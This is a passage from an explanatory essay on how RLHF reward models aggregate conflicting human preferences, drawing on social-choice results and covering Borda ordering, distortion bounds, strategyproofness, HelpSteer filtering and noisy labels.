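|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 51% | 0.80 |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% | 1.51 |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% | 0 |

B gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers A to B. The fitted rewards imply that A beats B only a third of the time, but A wins 51% of their comparisons.

The rewards always come out in the order of the Borda scores, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. If the model predicts too low an average win rate for an answer, raising its reward improves the fit. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average therefore equals its real one. B's predicted win rates are 67% against A and 82% against C, for example, which average 74.5%. Against the same mix of opponents, a higher reward always means a higher predicted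 average, so the two orders must agree. (Counting each answer as drawing with itself makes the mix the same for all of them.)

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the key equation in a 1929 paper on ranking chess tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell applied it to RLHF in 2023.

The theorem requires ideal conditions. The developers must have enough data to know the true win rate for every pair and must draw both answers in each comparison independently from the same pool. The reward model must be able to give each answer any reward, and a best fit with finite rewards must exist. An answer that won every comparison would break the last condition, because raising its reward would always improve the fit.

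Borda scoring rewards broad acceptability, which can be good. Nobody ranks B last, while 49 raters rank A last. But B leads only because C is in the pool. Without C, A would beat B by 51 to 49 and get the higher reward, even though no rater had changed their mind. Range normalisation had the same weakness when a candidate withdrew.

Language models make this more likely, because they often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and others that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others in the pool. It guarantees that adding a near-copy barely changes the rewards, provided that raters' preferences change only gradually between similar answers. It wouldn't necessarily help here, because every rater notices the clumsy sentence.

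Many developers also replace conflicting choices about a pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of head-to-head majorities they win. A would then come first, with two wins to B's one. However, a majority of 51% would count the same as one of 99%.

Raters can also manipulate the Borda score. If all 51 of A's supporters falsely prefer C to B, B's score falls to 49% and A wins with 51%. This works only if at least 48 of them do it, so it takes a well-organised bloc rather than one extreme rater.

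### How strong preferences lose weight

A single comparison shows which option a person prefers, but not by how much. Repeated comparisons give some information about strength if people with mild preferences choose less consistently, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. But as preferences get stronger, choice rates soon approach 100%, and any further increase in strength barely changes them.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example of how badly reward models can combine conflicting raters. A population compares two options. The first has a utility of 0 for everyone. The second has a utility of 1 for 70% of people and a negative utility for the other 30%.

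| Utility for the 30% | Average utility | Comparisons the option wins | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.4 | 59.2% | 0.37 |
| −3 | −0.2 | 52.6% | 0.10 |
| −10 | −2.3 | 51.2% | 0.05 |
| −100 | −29.3 | 51.2% | 0.05 |

In the third row, the mild majority chooses the option 73% of the time and the minority almost never does, so the option wins 0.7 × 73% ≈ 51% of comparisons. It therefore gets a positive reward even though its average utility is −2.3. Making the minority's loss ten times worse changes the win rate by less than 0.01 percentage points, because the minority already rejects the option almost every time.

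With a sum, a few people with large numbers can outweigh everyone else. Here the problem is the opposite, because those few people can't outweigh the others even if their numbers are honest.

Further training can turn this narrow win into a near-certainty. Developers push the system towards outputs with higher rewards, but usually limit how far it may move from its starting point. The best solution multiplies each output's original probability by e^(tr), where r is the reward and t is the strength of the push. If the system starts by choosing the option half the time, t = 10 raises this to 62% and t = 100 raises it to 99%.

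### The reweighting result

Aouad and colleagues also describe this bias for rewards built from many features of an output, such as its length or tone. Each person has a list of weights θ, one for each feature, and values an output by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. Average utility, the total that Harsanyi's theorem supports, uses the plain average of everyone's weights. If the differences between the compared outputs follow a bell curve, the fitted reward instead points in the direction of

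the average of w(θ) × θ,

where w(θ) is the average of p(1 − p) over all comparisons and p is the chance that this person picks the first output. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 for someone who chooses at random and close to 0 for someone who is nearly certain, so the fit gives most weight to the least decided people.

As preferences get stronger, w(θ) shrinks in proportion, so the product w(θ) × θ levels off instead of falling to zero. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude that, in the limit, the method ignores the people who care most. With a single feature whose differences have a variance of 1, a person with a weight of 10 gets about a fifth of the multiplier of a person with a weight of 1, and so has 1.9 times as much influence. Even a person with a weight of 1,000 has at most 1.93 times the influence of a person with a weight of 1. In the 70/30 example,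 the option won 51% of comparisons, but it would have won 73% without the minority.

If developers collect numerical ratings and fit the reward by least squares, the fitted reward is the average rating, so strong preferences keep their full weight. If seven people rate the option 1 and three rate it −10, the reward is −2.3, as it should be. But if one of the seven dishonestly rates it −100, the reward drops to −12.4. If developers collect comparisons instead, this person can do the most damage by voting against the option every time, which lowers its win rate from 51% to 44%. This changes the sign of the reward because the win rate was close to 50%, but a rater who makes a tenth of the comparisons can never move the win rate by more than ten percentage points.

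The limit applies to each comparison, not to each person, so someone who supplies half the comparisons has half the influence, regardless of how strong their views are.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

Fitting the same data better can't always solve the problem. Suppose everyone in a second population values the option at 0.047. It wins 51.2% of comparisons there too, but its average utility is positive. If each person makes one comparison, the two populations produce the same data, so no method can tell whether the option does good or harm on average. Halpern and colleagues explain that this kind of ambiguity arises whenever the chance of choosing an option isn't linear in the difference in utility.

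Developers therefore need to collect more information or make an assumption about the population. Asking each person twice would help in this case. If the two answers are independent, 37% of the 70/30 population would choose the option both times, compared with 26% of the uniform one. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per person reveal the whole distribution of preferences. Halpern and colleagues add that the time a person takes to choose may show how strongly they feel. Aouad and colleagues instead assume that people's utilities are symmetrical around the average, which isn't true of the 70/30 population. Under that assumption, their sign estimator recovers the right order from single comparisons.

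### Distortion

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses distortion, a measure from voting theory, to quantify how much average utility a method can lose because it learns only from comparisons. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A method with a distortion of 5 may deliver only a fifth of what was possible.

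The theorems assume that each person's utilities u lie between 0 and 1, and that the person chooses x over y with probability 1/(1 + e^−β(u(x) − u(y))). β measures how closely people's choices follow their utilities. At β = 0 people choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the option they prefer.

| β | Chance of choosing an option that is 0.1 better | Chance of choosing an option that is 1 better | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
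|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 62% | 99.3% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 73% | 99.995% | 5.0 |

The last column is for one comparison per person, and its values are close to β/2 when β is large. For example, when β = 10, suppose one person in a hundred gives option B a utility of 1 and every other option 0, while everyone else gives B 0 and every other option 0.00202. B's average utility is 0.01, five times that of any other option. But the few strong preferences for B exactly offset the many slight preferences against it, so every option wins half its comparisons. With thousands of options, a method has almost no chance of finding B.

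Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't fit rewards. Nash learning treats the comparisons as a game in which two players each choose a lottery over outputs and try to produce the output that raters prefer. Training moves the system towards a lottery that no other lottery beats more than half the time. Among the three answers above, that lottery always gives A, which beats both of the others. If majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x by equal margins, each output gets a probability of one third.

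| | No limit on how far training can move the system | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Between about β and a multiple of β² | Grows at least exponentially with β, and can be infinite |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |

These bounds describe how distortion grows for large β. In the worst case, with β = 10 and no limit on training, Nash learning delivers about a fifth of the best possible average utility, while RLHF may deliver only about a tenth. Nash learning is the best possible method as measured by distortion when each person makes one comparison.

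The second column is closer to practice, because developers limit how far training can move a system. Gölz and colleagues compare each method with the best system allowed by the same limit. Doubling β doubles the distortion of Nash learning but can square that of RLHF. Without a limit, only the order of the rewards matters, because the system can always give the output with the highest reward, but with a limit, the gaps between rewards matter too. The distortion of RLHF can be infinite if developers choose the two outputs in a comparison together instead of drawing them independently. The same results apply to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the system on comparisons without building a separate reward model.

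These are worst cases, and they don't show how much utility RLHF loses with typical raters. They also assume that the sum of utilities is the right goal. In the example, B has the highest total utility, but it pleases one person in a hundred and gives everyone else nothing. Someone who thinks such a small minority shouldn't decide the outcome would not count missing B as a failure.

### When the reward has to use features

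A real reward model can't give every output an independent score, because it has to score outputs that nobody has rated. Theorists often study the simplest case, where the reward is a weighted sum of an output's features. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that fitting the Bradley–Terry model with such a reward can violate unanimity, meaning that one output can get a lower reward than another even though every rater prefers the first. The result also holds for a wide class of similar fitting methods.

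For example, suppose raters compare four answers. Everyone values accuracy, but 70% of raters like long answers and 30% like short ones.

| | Words | Accuracy | Order for 70% of raters | Order for 30% of raters | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80% | 3rd | 1st | 0 |
| B | 100 | 79% | 4th | 2nd | 0.03 |
| C | 200 | 80% | 2nd | 3rd | 0.53 |
| D | 400 | 100% | 1st | 4th | 1.09 |

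Every rater prefers A to B, which is equally long but less accurate. Yet the fitted model puts a negative weight on accuracy, so it gives B the higher reward. D is 300 words longer than A and C is only 100 words longer, so a model that rewards length predicts that D will beat A by a much bigger margin than C does. But the same 70% of raters prefer each of them to A. The model can account for D's lower-than-predicted margin only by penalizing something else about D, and D's other distinctive feature is its accuracy. The comparison of A with B favors a positive weight on accuracy, but only weakly, because their accuracy differs by a single point.

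The fit also violates majority consistency, which requires the rewards to follow the majority preferences whenever those preferences contain no cycle. Majorities here rank the answers D, C, A, B. Different weights could have produced that order, for instance by rewarding both length and accuracy.

Ge and colleagues proposed a rule that satisfies both conditions. It fills the ranking one place at a time, starting with the answers that win the most head-to-head majorities. An answer gets a place only if some weighted sum of features can put it there while respecting every unanimous preference. The guarantee assumes that each rater's ranking comes from such a weighted sum.

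In a 2026 follow-up, Hollender and Kraiczy found that the problem persists even with more complicated formulas, as long as they are polynomials with a fixed maximum degree. Two other follow-ups describe their remedy differently. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) write in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that balancing the comparisons secures unanimity but not majority consistency. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) write in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a reweighted fit secures both.

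Nasipuri and colleagues also correct a mistake in Ge's proof that doesn't affect the result. They then let each output's reward differ slightly from the weighted sum and calculate the smallest total correction that satisfies the two conditions. In the example, raising A's reward by a little over 0.03 would be enough. But a correction for A can't be used to correct an answer that nobody has rated, so the developers must use the weighted sum alone for new outputs. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore choose weights that need few corrections. On real data from raters, these weights produced 16% fewer violations than the Bradley–Terry fit.

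Adding features can help the model tell outputs apart, but Dong and colleagues show that it can also expose conflicts that no reward can resolve. Suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each in two thirds of comparisons. If the features don't distinguish x from z, the model must give both the same reward and wrongly predict that each beats the other half the time. If the features distinguish all three, matching each win rate requires the winner's reward to exceed the loser's by ln 2, or about 0.69. Adding the three differences would put x's reward about 2.08 above itself, which is impossible. In experiments on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

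### One dishonest rater

Developers who know which rater made each comparison can fit a separate reward for each person and add the rewards up. This recovers some of the strength of people's preferences, but it brings back the problem of exaggeration. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters and two features. Output a scores 0.5 on both features, while output b scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second.

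| | Value of a | Value of b |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, true weights 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2, true weights 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Honest total | 1 | 0.75 |
| Rater 1, reported weights 1 and −1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total with the false report | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Rater 1 doesn't care about the second feature, but gets b by pretending to dislike it. Raters misreport their weights by choosing between outputs as someone with the false weights would.

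One rater who misreports their preferences can eliminate almost all of the true total value. Suppose ten raters each value output a at nearly 1, and an eleventh values it at 0. Output b is worth 0.01 to the eleventh rater and nothing to anyone else, but it scores highly on a feature that nobody cares about. If the method accepts weights of up to 10, the eleventh rater can claim to put a very large weight on that feature. The reported total for b then slightly exceeds the total for a, so the method chooses b and the true total falls from nearly 10 to 0.01.

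This attack works because the eleventh rater can report much larger weights than the others. If the developers rescaled every rater's weights to the same overall size, the other ten would win easily. But rescaling wouldn't stop rater 1 in the table, whose false report would still give b a total of 0.53 against 0.5 for a.

Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method can deliver as little as 1/k of the best possible total. Their proof gives each output its own feature, which turns the problem into an election, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. The method must therefore let one rater decide or ignore all but two outputs. If one rater decides, the method may choose an output that is worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to anyone else, even when another output would have been worth almost 1 to each of the others. The same limit applies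 to randomized methods.

### The pessimistic median

To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption about which combinations of features a system can achieve. Their method then has five steps:

1. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to each rater's comparisons separately, which gives an estimate of that person's weights.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that are consistent with the data.
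3. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights. Since the weights are uncertain, this gives a set of possible medians.
4. Judge every possible way for the system to behave by its value under the least favourable of these medians.
5. Choose the behaviour with the highest value.

Suppose three raters care about two features of a chatbot, warmth and detail, and there is enough data to know their weights exactly.

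| | Warmth | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Rater 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Rater 3 | −10 | 3 |
| Sum | −7 | 2 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |

The best chatbot is as cold and detailed as possible under the sum, and as warm and detailed as possible under the median. Rater 3 can't change this by reporting −100 for warmth.

The pessimistic part matters when data are scarce. For example, if each feature can range from −1 to 1 and the median weight on warmth could be anywhere from −0.2 to 2, the value of maximum warmth could be as low as −0.2 and the value of maximum coldness as low as −2. The method therefore chooses a neutral tone, which has a value of 0.

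The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can change a median in a way that benefits a rater who reports falsely. The most a rater can expect to gain is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater, so quadrupling the comparisons halves the possible gain. The comparisons must also cover everything the system might be trained to do, since a false report could push it in any direction.

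### Testing the box assumption

The extra assumption is that the achievable averages of the features fill a box, meaning that the system can reach any level of warmth together with any level of detail. The best behaviour then takes each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative, which amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature. A rater who likes warmth therefore cannot gain by claiming to dislike it, and may lose.

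Without a box, the features depend on one another and this argument fails. Suppose there are three possible outputs, each with its own feature, as in the impossibility proof. The features are then the probabilities of giving each output, which must add up to 1, so they fill a triangle instead of a box. The method picks the output with the highest median score, as in the election by median grade, where a voter could help A win by cutting B's grade from 7 to 0. So the box assumption avoids the impossibility result only by excluding the cases that prove it.

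The assumption is also hard to satisfy in practice. A chatbot can't give an answer that is both as brief and as thorough as possible. With ten features, the box has 1,024 corners, and a single question must have an answer at each one. Averaging over many questions makes this easier if some questions let the system vary one feature without affecting the others. But a language model may represent an answer with thousands of features, many of which are likely to rise and fall together.

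Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that their method approaches the best possible average utility as the number of raters, k, and the number of comparisons from each rater, n, grow. The bound on its shortfall has two parts, proportional to √(d/k) and k√(d/n). The second part increases with the number of raters, so doubling the raters requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep it constant.

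The first part relies on the claim that the median approaches the mean as the number of raters grows. This is true if people's weights are spread symmetrically, but not in general. Suppose 70% of raters give warmth a weight of 1 and 30% give it −10. Adding more raters in these proportions leaves the median at 1 and the mean near −2.3. The method therefore makes the system as warm as possible, which gives an average utility of −2.3. Making it as cold as possible would have given 2.3.

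## Experiments on reward models with extreme, strategic or false feedback

The theorems about reward models start from raters' original judgements, but developers often edit those judgements before training on them. This editing is also a way of combining raters' judgements. Two public datasets from NVIDIA, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, come with a detailed account of the editing.

### How HelpSteer treats outlying scores

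In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated AI systems' answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. Three people rated each answer at first. If their helpfulness scores were more than 2 points apart, two more people rated it, and the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed best. If those three were still more than 2 points apart, the researchers discarded the sample, which happened about 10% of the time.

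The rule drops the two scores furthest from the tightest group of three. It resembles a trimmed mean, except that both dropped scores may lie on the same side of that group.

| Five ratings | Mean | Median | Mean without highest and lowest | Mean of the closest three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 2.2 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0, 0, 1, 4, 4 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 0, 0, 3, 4, 4 | 2.2 | 3 | 2.3 | 3.7 |

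The last two rows differ only in the middle rater's score. When that score changes from 1 to 3, the median rises by 2 points and the mean of the closest three rises by 3.3, because the second method averages whichever side has three raters and drops the other two. This protects the result from a lone extreme rater, but when opinion is split it gives the middle rater even more power than the median does.

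On average 3.41 people rated each sample, so only about a fifth of samples needed the extra two raters, and the first three must have agreed fairly often. Yet the researchers and their contractor excluded roughly half of all annotations. Dropping two ratings from a fifth of the samples accounts for about 12% of annotations, so quality checks probably removed a large part of the rest. These checks included removing everything from annotators who seemed untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others, a description that fits careful annotators with unusual tastes as well as careless ones.

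Agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), rose from 0.47 to 0.71 during the project and to 0.79 after the final filter. Some of the rise came from clearer instructions, but a filter that removes disagreement raises kappa whether or not the remaining scores are more accurate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people may also differ because the task is subjective, and chose the 2-point limit as a compromise.

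A reward model built on Llama 3 70B and trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. The same model scored 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer, where only one person rated each answer. The questions, answers and instructions had also changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

These reward models learn to predict the ratings by least squares, which normally lets strong opinions count in full, but the strongest opinions may already be missing from the data before training starts.

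### Why HelpSteer3 contains no open conflicts

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected judgements from more than 6,400 annotators on over 40,000 pairs of answers. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no 0. The researchers again kept the three judgements that agreed best, dropped the pair if those were more than 2 points apart, and otherwise averaged them and rounded to a whole number.

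Annotators could also mark both answers as invalid, and the researchers removed a pair if even one annotator did so. A single rater can therefore remove a pair, even though they can't swing its score with an extreme number.

The rest of the rule means that the reward model is trained only on comparisons where all three remaining annotators chose the same answer. The scale skips 0, so two judgements on opposite sides are within 2 points of each other only if they are −1 and 1. If the three annotators disagree about which answer is better, their judgements can therefore pass the filter only as −1, −1, 1 or −1, 1, 1. These average −1/3 and 1/3, which both round to 0 and count as ties, and the researchers left ties out of reward-model training.

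This filter makes the labels clean but hides disagreement. If 70% of people mildly prefer one answer and 30% strongly prefer the other, three ratings of 1, 1 and −3 fail the filter, while three ratings from the majority pass. The reward model therefore trains on the pair as if raters agreed, or doesn't train on it at all.

### Whether strong judgements are more reliable

If people who say "much better" are right more often than people who say "slightly better", developers lose useful information when they discount strong judgements. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, looked for evidence of this pattern in HelpSteer3. They set aside one annotator's judgement of a pair of answers and kept the case only if the remaining annotators all favoured the same answer. Then they checked whether the first annotator had favoured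 it too.

| Average strength among the remaining annotators | Judgements set aside | Share that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Agreement was 3.65 percentage points higher in the strongest group than in the weakest (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 4.3). The result was similar on a much larger part of the dataset.

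HelpSteer3's filter would produce this pattern by itself. The researchers discarded a pair if its trio of judgements was more than 2 points apart, so the only split that could remain was two mild judgements on one side and one mild judgement on the other. When the odd one out is set aside, the other two have an average strength of exactly 1, so the disagreement always falls in the weakest group. The two stronger groups therefore had to reach 100% agreement, however unreliable strong judgements are.

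Khorasani and colleagues warn that their figures hold only where the remaining annotators agree, and that the strengths are not calibrated measures of confidence. The audit also gives almost no reason either to trust strong judgements or to discount them. A better test would use all the annotations from before filtering.

The same paper has more direct evidence on whether the strength of a preference is useful in training. Ordinary direct preference optimisation uses only which answer annotators preferred. A variant adds a margin, which requires the preferred answer to lead by more when the annotators' preference was stronger. The researchers trained two small language models with each method and used a separate reward model to judge their answers to new questions.

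| | Wins for the margin variant, 400 questions | Wins for the margin variant, 800 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 1 billion parameters | 50.5% | 50.6% |
| Model with 8 billion parameters | 58.1% | 54.8% |

Strength made no visible difference to the smaller model and helped the larger one a little. Khorasani and colleagues' best method had win rates of 68.0% and 65.3% with the larger model. That method also corrects for answer length and learns how strongly to enforce the margin on each question. Without the learned margin adjustment, the win rates were 62.0% and 56.6%. All these results come from one training run per method, judged by a reward model, on data from which the sharpest disagreements had already been removed.

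Margins would give a rater who exaggerates surprisingly little extra influence. If each step of strength adds 1 to the margin and two answers have equal rewards, a "much better" rating pushes the rewards apart with a gradient of 0.95, and a "slightly better" rating with 0.73. A minority that always says "much better" would therefore need more than 43% of the comparisons to beat a majority that always says "slightly better". If the developers instead averaged the ratings as numbers from −3 to 3, the minority would need just over 25%.

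Strength may also depend on which company manages the annotators. In HelpSteer3, most judgements on general, science and programming questions cluster around −2 and 2, while those on questions in other languages cluster around 0. A different company supplied the annotators for the questions in other languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgements, or that the questions in other languages may have been easier, so that the answers differed less. If the first explanation is right, a 2 from the first company means about the same as a 1 from the other, and a developer who uses strengths as margins will require larger score gaps on the first company's questions even though the preferences are no stronger.

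### How many false labels it takes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, cite reports of more than 20% noise in many preference datasets, and studies in which flipped labels seriously damaged the trained system. The 20% figure may include honest disagreement, because preference data have no answer key. In a population split 70 to 30, a researcher who treats the majority's choice as correct would count 30% of labels as noise even if every rater answered honestly.

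The damage depends mostly on whether the false labels favour the same answer. In Liu and colleagues' model, an annotator either judges a pair carefully or flips a coin. Coin flips pull every win rate towards 50%, but with enough data they don't change which answer leads. False labels that all oppose the leading answer can reverse its lead.

| Honest win rate | If 20% of labels are coin flips | If 20% of labels all oppose the answer | One-sided false labels needed to cancel its lead |
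|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50.8% | 40.8% | 2.0% |
| 55% | 54.0% | 44.0% | 9.1% |
| 60% | 58.0% | 48.0% | 16.7% |
| 80% | 74.0% | 64.0% | 37.5% |
| 95% | 86.0% | 76.0% | 47.4% |

A clear preference is hard to overturn, but 2% false labels are enough to overturn a near-tie. Near-ties matter because further training can magnify the small difference between the options. The percentages are shares of the labels on the comparison in question, so a handful of false labels may be a large share on a subject that few annotators see.

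Collecting several judgements for each pair is a good defence against liars who act separately. If one annotator in ten lies and the pairs are handed out at random, three or more of a pair's five annotators will be liars less than 1% of the time. HelpSteer's rule, which averages the three closest ratings, is slightly less safe because two liars can distort the average when the honest ratings are scattered. For example, if honest annotators rate an answer 0, 2 and 3 and two liars rate it 4, the closest three ratings are 3, 4 and 4, which average 3.7, while the honest ratings average 1.7.

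Another option is to look for bad annotators rather than bad labels. Companies commonly compare annotators with an expert, which Liu and colleagues criticise because honest people have different tastes. If an annotator picks the blunter of two answers 90% of the time and the expert picks it 10% of the time, they will agree on only 18% of such pairs. Someone who flips a coin will agree with the expert on 50%, so the careless annotator looks better than the careful one.

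Liu and colleagues propose checking annotators for self-consistency instead. If the careful annotator sees the same kind of pair twice, her two choices will match 82% of the time, while the coin flipper's will still match 50% of the time. They also study how to pay annotators based on these checks. As the number of checks grows, pay that rises steadily with measured quality approaches the ideal contract faster than a single bonus for passing a threshold.

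This catches lazy raters but not malicious ones, because someone who always votes against the same kind of answer is perfectly consistent and would collect the full payment.

### Training methods that expect false labels

Developers who can't remove the false labels can change how the reward model learns from them. Liu and colleagues list several methods, including filters, softer labels and loss functions designed to tolerate errors. What each method can recover depends on its assumptions about the errors.

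The simplest assumption is that a known share ε of labels has been flipped at random. The true win rate is then

(observed win rate − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

The formula works well for careless annotators but can increase the error when a bloc of annotators votes the same way. If honest raters choose an answer 60% of the time and 20% of labels are flipped at random, developers observe 56%, and the formula recovers the 60%. If the false 20% all oppose the answer, developers observe 48%, and the formula lowers this to 47%, which is further from the truth.

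A second approach doesn't require knowing the share in advance. The model can treat part of any comparison as an error, but doing so incurs a penalty. This lowers the maximum influence of a single comparison on the fit. With a maximum of 0.5 instead of the usual 1, an answer that wins 80% of its comparisons gets a predicted win rate of 87.5%, because the model treats some of its losses as errors.

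The other 20% may have been mistakes. But if they came from honest people who disagreed, the method has made a minority look smaller than it is. It also can't correct the earlier 70/30 example, where the harmful option narrowly won, because with two options the ceiling widens the winner's lead and never changes the winner.

### Predicting a spread of rewards

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proposed distributional preference learning in the same 2023 paper that connected RLHF with the Borda score. Their model predicts a range of possible rewards for each answer rather than one number. A wide range suggests that the raters were judging by different standards, so a developer can use the model to identify disagreement without deciding which labels are errors.

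They tested it on a mixture of labels from people who judged answers by helpfulness and others who judged them by harmlessness. These aims conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. Suppose a full answer to such a request is worth 4 to the first group and −4 to the second, while a polite refusal is worth −1 and 0. If the groups are equally large, the dangerous answer has the higher average, 0 to −0.5. But its lowest value is −4, compared with −1 for the refusal, so a cautious developer can put the refusal first by ranking answers by the low end of their range. In the experiments, ranking this way made the reward model less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to get around a system's safeguards.

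Ranking answers by the low end of the reward distribution is close to maximin and, like maximin, lets a small group of raters veto an answer. If the developer scores each answer by the 10th percentile of raters' rewards, slightly more than a tenth of raters can give any answer a low score by consistently rejecting it. The method also has to infer the spread of rewards from pooled choices, which can look the same whether raters are nearly indifferent or strongly divided.

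Some later researchers stopped trying to describe the disagreement and looked for a better way to estimate the average. Others fitted a reward model to each person and combined the models explicitly.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues took the first route. An ordinary reward model is fitted to match each win rate, so it matters whether an answer wins 60% or 90% of the time. Their sign estimator instead maximizes the number of comparisons in which the chosen answer gets the higher reward. When opinions are spread symmetrically around the average, an answer wins more than half its comparisons against another exactly when its average utility is higher, so following the majority on each pair gives the right order.

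The sign estimator would fix the earlier example in which a reward model penalised accuracy to account for a long answer's winning margin. The estimator ignores margins, so it would reward both length and accuracy and match the majority preference in every comparison.

The number of correct answers is hard to optimise directly because a small change in the reward usually doesn't alter it, so the training procedure gets no signal about how to improve. Aouad and colleagues replace the count with a smooth curve that they gradually sharpen. This also makes a stray false label against a clear favourite matter very little, though they don't emphasise this effect. If an answer leads by 5, a choice against it produces a gradient of magnitude 0.99 in the Bradley–Terry fit but only about 0.01 under the smooth curve before it is sharpened.

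To test the method, the researchers needed a population whose true average they knew, so they used 200 "digital twins", simulated people based on real Americans' answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs from a dataset on helpfulness. The researchers used these estimates to work out each twin's weights on 2,880 features, and treated the average weights as the truth. They then simulated individual choices and gave both methods the same data.

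| | Standard RLHF | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between the estimated and true average weights | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs on which the estimate and the true average disagree | 12% | 8% |

An angle of 0° would mean a perfect estimate, and 90° would mean one unrelated to the truth, so the sign estimator was clearly better but still far from accurate. It also beat a method that sorts raters into groups and fits a reward for each group, even though that method used information about which rater made each choice. The advantage grew when the researchers exaggerated the differences between the twins.

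The population wasn't constructed to be symmetrical, which is encouraging, but it was a mild test. On a typical pair of answers, two twins differed by only about ten percentage points in how likely they were to choose a given one. A language model supplied all their opinions, none of them lied, and no small group had far more at stake than the rest.

With such a group, the method can fail completely. In the lopsided 70/30 example, the sign estimator picks the harmful option, just as RLHF does, because that option wins slightly more than half the comparisons. One-sided false labels are also dangerous because the estimator follows whichever side has more than half the labels. Its theoretical error also shrinks slowly, and halving it takes about eight times as much data.

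### Letting personal reward models vote

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) fits a small reward model to each rater, gathers some of these models into a jury, and has them rank several possible answers. A voting rule then picks the answer the user sees. This makes the way of combining raters a deliberate choice that anyone can inspect and change.

The demonstration used simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Freedman set their moral outlooks by hand; for example, most of the 16th-century group cared a great deal about authority and purity. Each person's reward model learned from 20 comparisons and then ordered 86–91% of new answer pairs correctly. Juries of 30 voted on questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four rules: plurality, which counts first choices; instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the answer with the fewest first choices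 and transfers those votes to the voters' next choices; the Borda count; and the Copeland rule.

When all the jurors came from one century, the rule made no difference in seven of nine cases. It mattered more on mixed juries, with ten people from each century.

| Question | Plurality and instant runoff | Borda and Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | The 16th-century jury's choice | The 20th-century jury's choice |
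| Marriage | The 16th-century jury's choice | The 20th-century jury's choice |
| Witchcraft | The choice of both | The choice of both |

These are the most frequent winners over 200 randomly drawn juries. The 16th-century jurors were only a third of the jury, but they agreed with one another far more than the others did, so their favourite often won under the rules that start from first choices. Under Borda and Copeland, which also use the rest of each ranking, the answer from the middle period won most often. A united minority of reward models can therefore dominate a vote without giving extreme scores if the rule depends mainly on first choices.

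Extreme scores wouldn't have helped anyone here, because the jurors submit rankings. Multiplying all of a juror's weights by a thousand leaves the ballot unchanged. Rankings would stop the rater in the previous section who won by claiming an enormous weight on a feature nobody cared about. They wouldn't stop a rater who lies about the order, and they give no extra influence to a juror for whom one answer would be a disaster.

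Freedman's comparison doesn't include the mean, trimmed mean or median of the jurors' scores, so it doesn't show how they would have performed against a united minority. She points out that the results illustrate how the system behaves, but come from too few questions and answers to show how often the choice of rule matters.
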